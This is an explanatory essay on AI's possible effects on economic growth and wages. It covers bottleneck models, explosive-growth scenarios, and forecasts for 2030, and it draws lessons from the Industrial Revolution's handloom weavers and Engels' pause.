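If s is 50%, doing ten times as much of the AI tasks raises output 1.8-fold. Even if those tasks become free and unlimited, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level, which is twice the old level if s is 50% and ten times if s is 90%.

For any elasticity σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti give the largest factor by which output can multiply as [1/(1 − s)] raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table shows values of this factor.

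| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the share of software in GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33%, about half of what labour earns | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Nobody knows which column fits AI. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

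People who quote these ceilings often forget two conditions. The share s refers to spending, so if AI takes over 90% of the tasks on a list, it may free much less than 90% of costs. The ceilings also assume that the people and machines AI frees do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the ceilings in the middle column would be squared, giving a fourfold gain at 50% and a hundredfold gain at 90%. People need time to retrain, so the lower figures are better guides to the first few years and the higher ones to later decades.

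### One model with two very different futures

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, growth can stay steady forever if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. People do ever fewer tasks, but those tasks take up so much of total spending that they limit the growth of the whole economy. If machines eventually do everything, including research, output can become infinite at a finite date.

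Their model took the pace of automation as given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas determine that pace, and automation helps produce new ideas. To measure past automation, they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many machines performed in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

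Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Growth therefore came mainly from handing more tasks to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. These estimates depend heavily on the chatbot's judgement, and the two economists call the measurement "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1.

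Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second simulation, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at about 0.5% a year.

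The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates are probably too early even if its mechanism is right. Jones and Tonetti also warned in March that their numbers might change. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) was citing their fastest case as 13% growth in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

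In the model, while capital's share of income is stable, output per worker grows at roughly the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), plus the small rate at which people improve. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times the historical rate.

### The case for an explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for explosive growth and found three ways AI could cause it. One is that AI workers could restore Kremer's feedback loop between output, population and ideas.

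The number of AI workers could also rise very quickly. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* calculates that the effective workforce would grow by more than 10% a year if computing costs no more than it does today and an AI worker needs about as much computing as a brain. An H100 chip roughly matches Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and costs less than many office workers earn in a year. But an AI system may need far more computing than a brain to do the same job, and Epoch AI treats this as a large uncertainty.

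The third way is a burst of automation, which can produce explosive growth for a while even when bottlenecks limit its total effect, because a ceiling on output does not limit how fast the economy can approach it. At an elasticity of 0.5, making half of all tasks free doubles output. If that took three years, output would grow by 26% a year until the boost ended. Making 90% of tasks free over ten years would also give 26% a year.

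Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* illustrates this with a simulation that includes bottlenecks. Growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though exceeding 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of them. The simulation's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. At that elasticity, if tasks that make up 30% of costs become free, output rises by about 70% even if the freed workers stay idle, which is enough for three years of growth near 20%.

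Explosive growth needs machines that are cheap relative to what they produce, as well as able to replace people. If technology stands still, the formula for robots that build robots also applies to a fully automated economy. The time machines take to earn back their cost is then the value of all capital, measured in years of output. Korinek and colleagues assume that America's capital is worth three and a half years of output and loses 5% of its value a year. If people invested a fifth of output, a fully automated economy whose machines were no more productive than today's capital would grow less than 1% a year. If capital were worth only one year of output, the economy would grow 15% a year.

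Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend. They concluded that none decisively rules it out. That is fair, but such obstacles could still make explosive growth unlikely.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues designed their three scenarios to represent the views of optimists and sceptics in one framework. Anthropic's institute published them in September 2026. All three assume that the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, that growth without AI would be 2% a year, and that AI affects only mental work.

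| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving when they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
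| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, the share of the economy's work that AI does would have to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, from about 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30%. Multiplying the first two rows gives the 30% figure, and the 1.4% figure uses the same measure.

The extreme scenario also requires a great deal of new capital. More than half of the extra output comes from additional machines and buildings, and the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The stock is worth three and a half years of output, so Americans would have to add about two years' worth of GDP. Unless foreigners paid for much of it, that would take about half of everything the country produced in the meantime. Korinek and colleagues say they assume a more flexible supply of capital than past saving would imply, because companies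 can build data centres quickly and raise money worldwide. With a less flexible supply, GDP is 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%.

Some of the model's assumptions instead make its estimate lower. The model leaves out robots and gives AI little effect on research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, and the model cannot produce a singularity. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably driven by AI that improves itself, but self-improvement enters the model only through the assumption that AI becomes very capable. The 15.4% is therefore what fast automation of office work would produce under generous assumptions about capital, and a real intelligence explosion could produce more.

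Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, but the paper lists its assumptions, and anyone can change them in an online version of the model. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the company does not say which future is most likely. Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Readers may still take the middle scenario for a forecast because it is in the middle.

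The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults and used their answers as inputs to the model. The median result was 5.3% annual growth, close to the substantial scenario. This is weak support for that scenario, because people disagreed widely about what AI can do. About 30% expected it to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Leaders of AI companies expect annual growth much higher than 5%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 10–15%, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to expect the economy to double in some years of the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas answer "Probably not" in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that textbook growth models can produce explosive growth, but they consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

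They ask readers to think about income levels before growth rates. Someone who expects to be twice as rich in fifteen years expects growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year makes people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, reaching ten times today's income by year fifteen takes about 25% a year over the other ten. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, compares ten years of growth at 20% to about 90 years at 2%, enough progress to go from covered wagons to rockets.

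This is a useful check on growth forecasts made without considering what they imply, but it is not evidence against fast growth. A tenfold rise in British incomes would have sounded absurd in 1760, and it happened, though it took more than two centuries.

Moll and Imas's main argument is that double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
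2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The best objection to the first condition is that automation may not have to cover the whole economy. In Epoch AI's simulation, automating 30% of tasks is enough for growth above 20%. But that result depends on the elasticity, and AI currently does far less than 30% of the work.

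The second condition, based on Quiggin's point about demand, is that people keep spending much of their money on the goods that automation makes cheap. They may instead spend most of it on what stays scarce, such as land, or on services they want from a person. Defenders of fast growth can answer that people also invent new uses for cheap things, as they did with computing, and that workers can move into the scarce services and produce more of them, but neither process can create more land in central London. This condition is probably the hardest to meet, because it still applies after AI can do almost everything.

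Demand could fall short if AI cut wages and the owners of machines saved their gains. But all output is someone's income, and owners who don't want to consume can invest in more machines. Governments can also tax and redistribute. The danger is greatest during a fast transition, when workers lose their pay before anyone has decided how to replace it. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves this problem out.

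Cyberattacks would have to be enormous to stop explosive growth on their own. If output would otherwise grow by 30% a year, attacks would need to destroy about 15% of it every year to bring growth down to 10%. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses. But the same weak links that slow growth also make an economy fragile. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that breaking one link, such as by hacking the financial system, can be very costly.

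Explosive growth may not require AI to automate research. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within twenty years raises growth to about 18% a year, mainly because plentiful machines replace scarce workers. Growth could be faster still if AI also automates research, provided that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

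Requiring five conditions makes double-digit growth look less likely than it may be. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. But AI good enough to automate the whole economy would probably automate research as well, so the conditions are not independent. The fifth may also not be needed. Moll and Imas are still right that a failure of any of the other four could keep growth in single digits. Their case is stronger for the next ten years, because double-digit growth would require the economy to change much faster than the adoption figures so far suggest.

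They have also bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their argument, since they would win even if growth reached 14%. Losing would also do them little harm in practice, because they would live in a much richer country.

### Why forecasters have not converged

Cunningham collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth and separated those of AI insiders from those of economists and institutions. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that almost all the economists expect growth below 3% a year, while the insiders expect much more, up to 30%. The insiders in such collections are often those with the boldest forecasts. In a survey of staff at AI companies, academic economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, published in March 2026, the median forecast in every group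 was growth of about 2.5% a year by 2030.

In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed a letter urging preparation for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune. Daron Acemoglu signed it, although he had estimated in 2024 that AI would add only 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The two views are compatible, because work and power can change greatly while GDP grows slowly, as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

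The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to bring the two sides together. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote an account with the institute, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. From June to October 2022 they went through four stages, starting with individual forecasts and ending with debates between teams. The organisers rewarded them for explaining their reasons well and for predicting what the other group would say.

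One forecasting question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially gave this a 5% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25%. After months of argument, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the AI experts' was still 25%, so the gap had widened from fivefold to tenfold.

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on the project and had to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still did not converge. But the organisers chose them for their views on whether AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity, so the result is only indirect evidence about growth.

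Economists and insiders each have an explanation for the other side's mistake. Moll and Imas suspect that insiders extrapolate from their own workplaces, where AI has transformed the work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to economists' belief in bottlenecks. Asterisk's essay, by a sceptic who has debated the question for years, says the arguments are too weak to change anyone's mind, so people keep their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has little to do with AI. It gives the example of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which growth explodes or continues as usual depending on the assumptions.

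Two people can respond correctly to the same evidence about explosive growth and end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. A sceptic who gave explosive growth a 5% probability should move to about 10%, while someone who gave it 25% should move to 40%. The sceptic would need evidence 19 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not to move from 5% to even odds.

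But the essay's explanation fits forecasts for the rest of the century better than forecasts for the next few years, which new data can test. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios give almost the same GDP until the end of 2027, but they differ sooner in how much work AI does. On the curves they use, AI would do about 2% of the economy's tasks at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one.

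## How workers fared in the Industrial Revolution and may fare with AI

AI could raise GDP a lot without raising wages much. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, output per worker seems to have grown for decades before most workers' pay caught up, and some skilled workers never recovered. Economists disagree about how long that delay lasted, what ended it, and whether the same thing would help workers whom AI replaces.

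### Engels' pause

In the 1840s Friedrich Engels, later the co-author of *The Communist Manifesto*, described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) reported that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

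Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new technology needed mills, machines and houses for a growing urban workforce, and extra labour was a poor substitute for them. He puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810. Owners of capital could therefore charge more for it, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment could grow only as profits and rents did. Investment rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Eventually there was enough capital to match the technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. When Allen removed population growth from his model, the pause almost vanished, because the economy no longer had to house and equip so many new workers.

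### The dispute over wages

Crafts used Allen's method to recalculate the rise in output per worker and got 39%. Newer data give 38%. The table compares this rise with four estimates of real wage growth over the same sixty years.

| Wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein, the source of the 12% | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
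| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

In Clark's estimate, wages grew faster than output during the period of the pause. Allen replies that a price index combining the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's is much closer to Feinstein's, and that wages stall for a time even in Clark's figures. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) point out in *Unreal wages?* that most wage records give pay per day, and nobody knows how many days people worked. They instead used the pay of workers hired by the year, and concluded that the older method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

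Crafts keeps Allen's wage data but disputes his claim that capitalists gained at workers' expense. Workers spent much of their pay on food, while the goods they made, such as cotton cloth, were becoming much cheaper. If the price of cloth halves and money wages stay the same, a mill owner has to sell twice as much cloth to pay each worker, yet the worker can buy no more bread. To find labour's share of national income, economists should therefore compare wages with the prices of what the country produced. On that measure, labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell from 56% to 44%. Crafts finds that profits also took a growing share, but at landowners' expense.

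Living standards probably lagged behind output during the Industrial Revolution, though by less than in the best-known estimates. The evidence that machines cut labour's share of income is much weaker, so the period is a poor precedent for the fear that AI will do so.

### The handloom weavers

Averages don't show what happened to workers whose particular skill a machine copied. Handloom weavers, the best-known victims of mechanization, at first benefited greatly from it. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. The mills produced huge amounts of cheap yarn, which only handloom weavers could turn into cloth. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that this nearly doubled weavers' earnings between 1793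 and 1817.

High pay also made it worthwhile to replace weavers with machines. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. The loom was still barely profitable, because factories worked longer hours, employed women at lower wages, and had a new machine for preparing yarn that let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned their earlier, lower wages, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed that looms reached only around 1820.

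| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | about 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% |

Weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, but it wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820, when most of the fall had already happened. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of weavers grew by 30% between 1806 and 1820, so competition among them must explain much of the early decline. The power loom then kept their pay from recovering.

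Weavers found it difficult to leave their trade. Cotton factories paid about 120 pence a week, employed mostly women and children, and did not grow fast enough to take in hundreds of thousands of weavers. Some weavers also refused factory work because they could choose their own hours at home. A Lancashire weaver earned about as much as a building labourer around 1770, but a quarter to a third as much by the middle of the nineteenth century.

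Something similar could happen with AI. When it automates one step of a job, people who do the next step may become more valuable for a while, as programmers who can check AI-written code are now. Their high salaries then give AI companies a reason to automate that step too.

### Why wages eventually rose

One explanation for higher wages is that new industries needed workers. From the 1830s, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of jobs, and manufacturers later hired more people for design, repair and clerical work. Allen thinks that new, more productive jobs like these were probably the immediate cause of the higher wages.

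New tasks matter because employers pay for what one more worker would add, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Suppose a workshop with ten people makes 100 items a day, then buys machines that let two people make 200. Output per worker has risen from 10 to 100. But if a third person would add nothing, the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one until new tasks give that person something useful to do.

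Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that even when technology creates new tasks for workers, somebody has to make employers share the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Later in the nineteenth century, trade unions and wider voting rights helped workers get higher pay and shorter hours. Acemoglu and Johnson add that people choose which technologies to develop, so inventors and factory owners did not have to use machines in ways that hurt workers.

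The timing suggests that new work and new capital started the rise in wages. By Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before Parliament gave large numbers of urban working men the vote in 1867 and unions secure legal status in 1871. Bargaining power may have mattered more afterwards, since wages grew by 1.61% a year from 1860 to 1900, while output per worker grew by only 1.03%.

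If new tasks were the main cause of workers' eventual gains in the Industrial Revolution, the outlook for workers now depends on whether people find new work faster than AI learns to do it. Power looms could only weave, so they could not take new jobs such as railway clerk, but an AI model that can do many office jobs may soon be able to do the new ones as well. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for humans.

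If bargaining power was the main cause of how workers fared in the Industrial Revolution, governments and unions can improve how they fare with AI. Acemoglu and Johnson want AI that gives workers better information for solving problems, and they warn against using it to monitor and control workers. But unions get their power from strikes, which cost employers money. If AI could do the work during a strike, workers would have to rely much more on their votes.

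In Allen's model, wages recovered because people had to work with the machines, so adding more machines eventually made labour scarce. If AI can replace people easily, companies can keep adding machines without running short of labour, and wages might not recover in the same way.

### Whether jobs would come back again

Britain as a whole never ran out of jobs during the Industrial Revolution, since growing industries absorbed workers who left farming. But for many weavers, good pay did not return within their working lives. People who worry about AI often hear that jobs came back last time, which overlooks what happened to these weavers.

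The machines of the Industrial Revolution mainly replaced physical strength and manual skill. People still had to plan and supervise the work, repair the machines and keep the accounts, so demand for human thought grew. AI replaces thought, and people have no obvious third ability to turn to. They can still do physical work that is difficult for robots, but if millions of office workers tried to become plumbers and carers, those jobs might become as crowded as weaving did.

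In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor".

In 1983 the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which tractors had replaced on farms. The history of horses shows why past experience can mislead. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 20 million in 1900, because railways brought more goods that horses had to haul to and from stations. Then engines became able to do nearly everything horses did, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

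The usual reply is that people's work will keep its value wherever AI is scarce, costly or unwanted. Suppose an hour on a set of chips is worth $500 when used to design drugs and $30 when used to answer letters. The owner will use the chips for drugs and pay a person to answer the letters, even if the AI would write better ones. AI may also cost too much for some jobs, such as repairing pipes in old houses. Many people would also rather have a human priest, nurse or footballer, however good the machine is.

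The scarcity of chips and the cost of AI protect workers only weakly, because chips can become plentiful and AI cheap. Once there are enough chips for every valuable use, some will run AI that answers letters, and if it does an hour's worth for $2, a person can't charge much more for the same work. Horses could still have pulled carts in 1960, but few owners would have earned enough from it to feed them. A preference for human workers is stronger protection, since cheaper AI does not remove it, though nobody knows how many jobs it would support. Unlike horses, people can also own machines and vote for governments that tax machines, so they could have good incomes even if their labour was worth little.

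### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), whose *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* updates a study they first released in August 2025. They used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

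Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

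Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher interest rates instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment gap, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 3.6 |
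| Exposure to interest rates | 18 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education may explain half of it. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this is hard to interpret, since AI may be affecting graduates' jobs because it is good at what formal education teaches. They also say that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, that the gap is smaller in national surveys, and that they have not shown that AI is the cause.

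Other studies have found mixed results. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a study of AI adoption by American and European firms that found no reduction in total employment so far. Both findings can be true, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

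AI has probably reduced hiring in some entry-level jobs, although the 19% figure may overstate its effect. So far, the number of young people in jobs exposed to AI has fallen while base pay has held up. This is almost the reverse of what happened to the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed while their numbers were still growing.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

In July 2026, Acemoglu and more than 200 others signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released on 13 July. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes most of it. The statement's first sentence says that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. The second compares the change with the Industrial Revolution and adds that it could come "over a vastly shorter time frame". The third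 mentions both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards.

In the last sentence, which the Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces, the signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. This is close to Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, and Johnson was one of those who signed.

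Sixteen Nobel laureates signed the statement, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). So did the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and, according to Lichtenberg (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement describes only what AI "may" and "could" do and proposes no particular tax, benefit or regulation, which partly explains why so many people could agree to it. Even an economist who thinks a transformation unlikely could sign it as a precaution. The signatures are good evidence that leading economists take the possibility seriously, but not of how likely they think it is.

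Korinek, who is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 to 43,000 over thirty years, which was long enough for many to grow old in the trade while their children learned another. If AI shrank an occupation as much in three years, most of the people who lost their work would be in mid-career.
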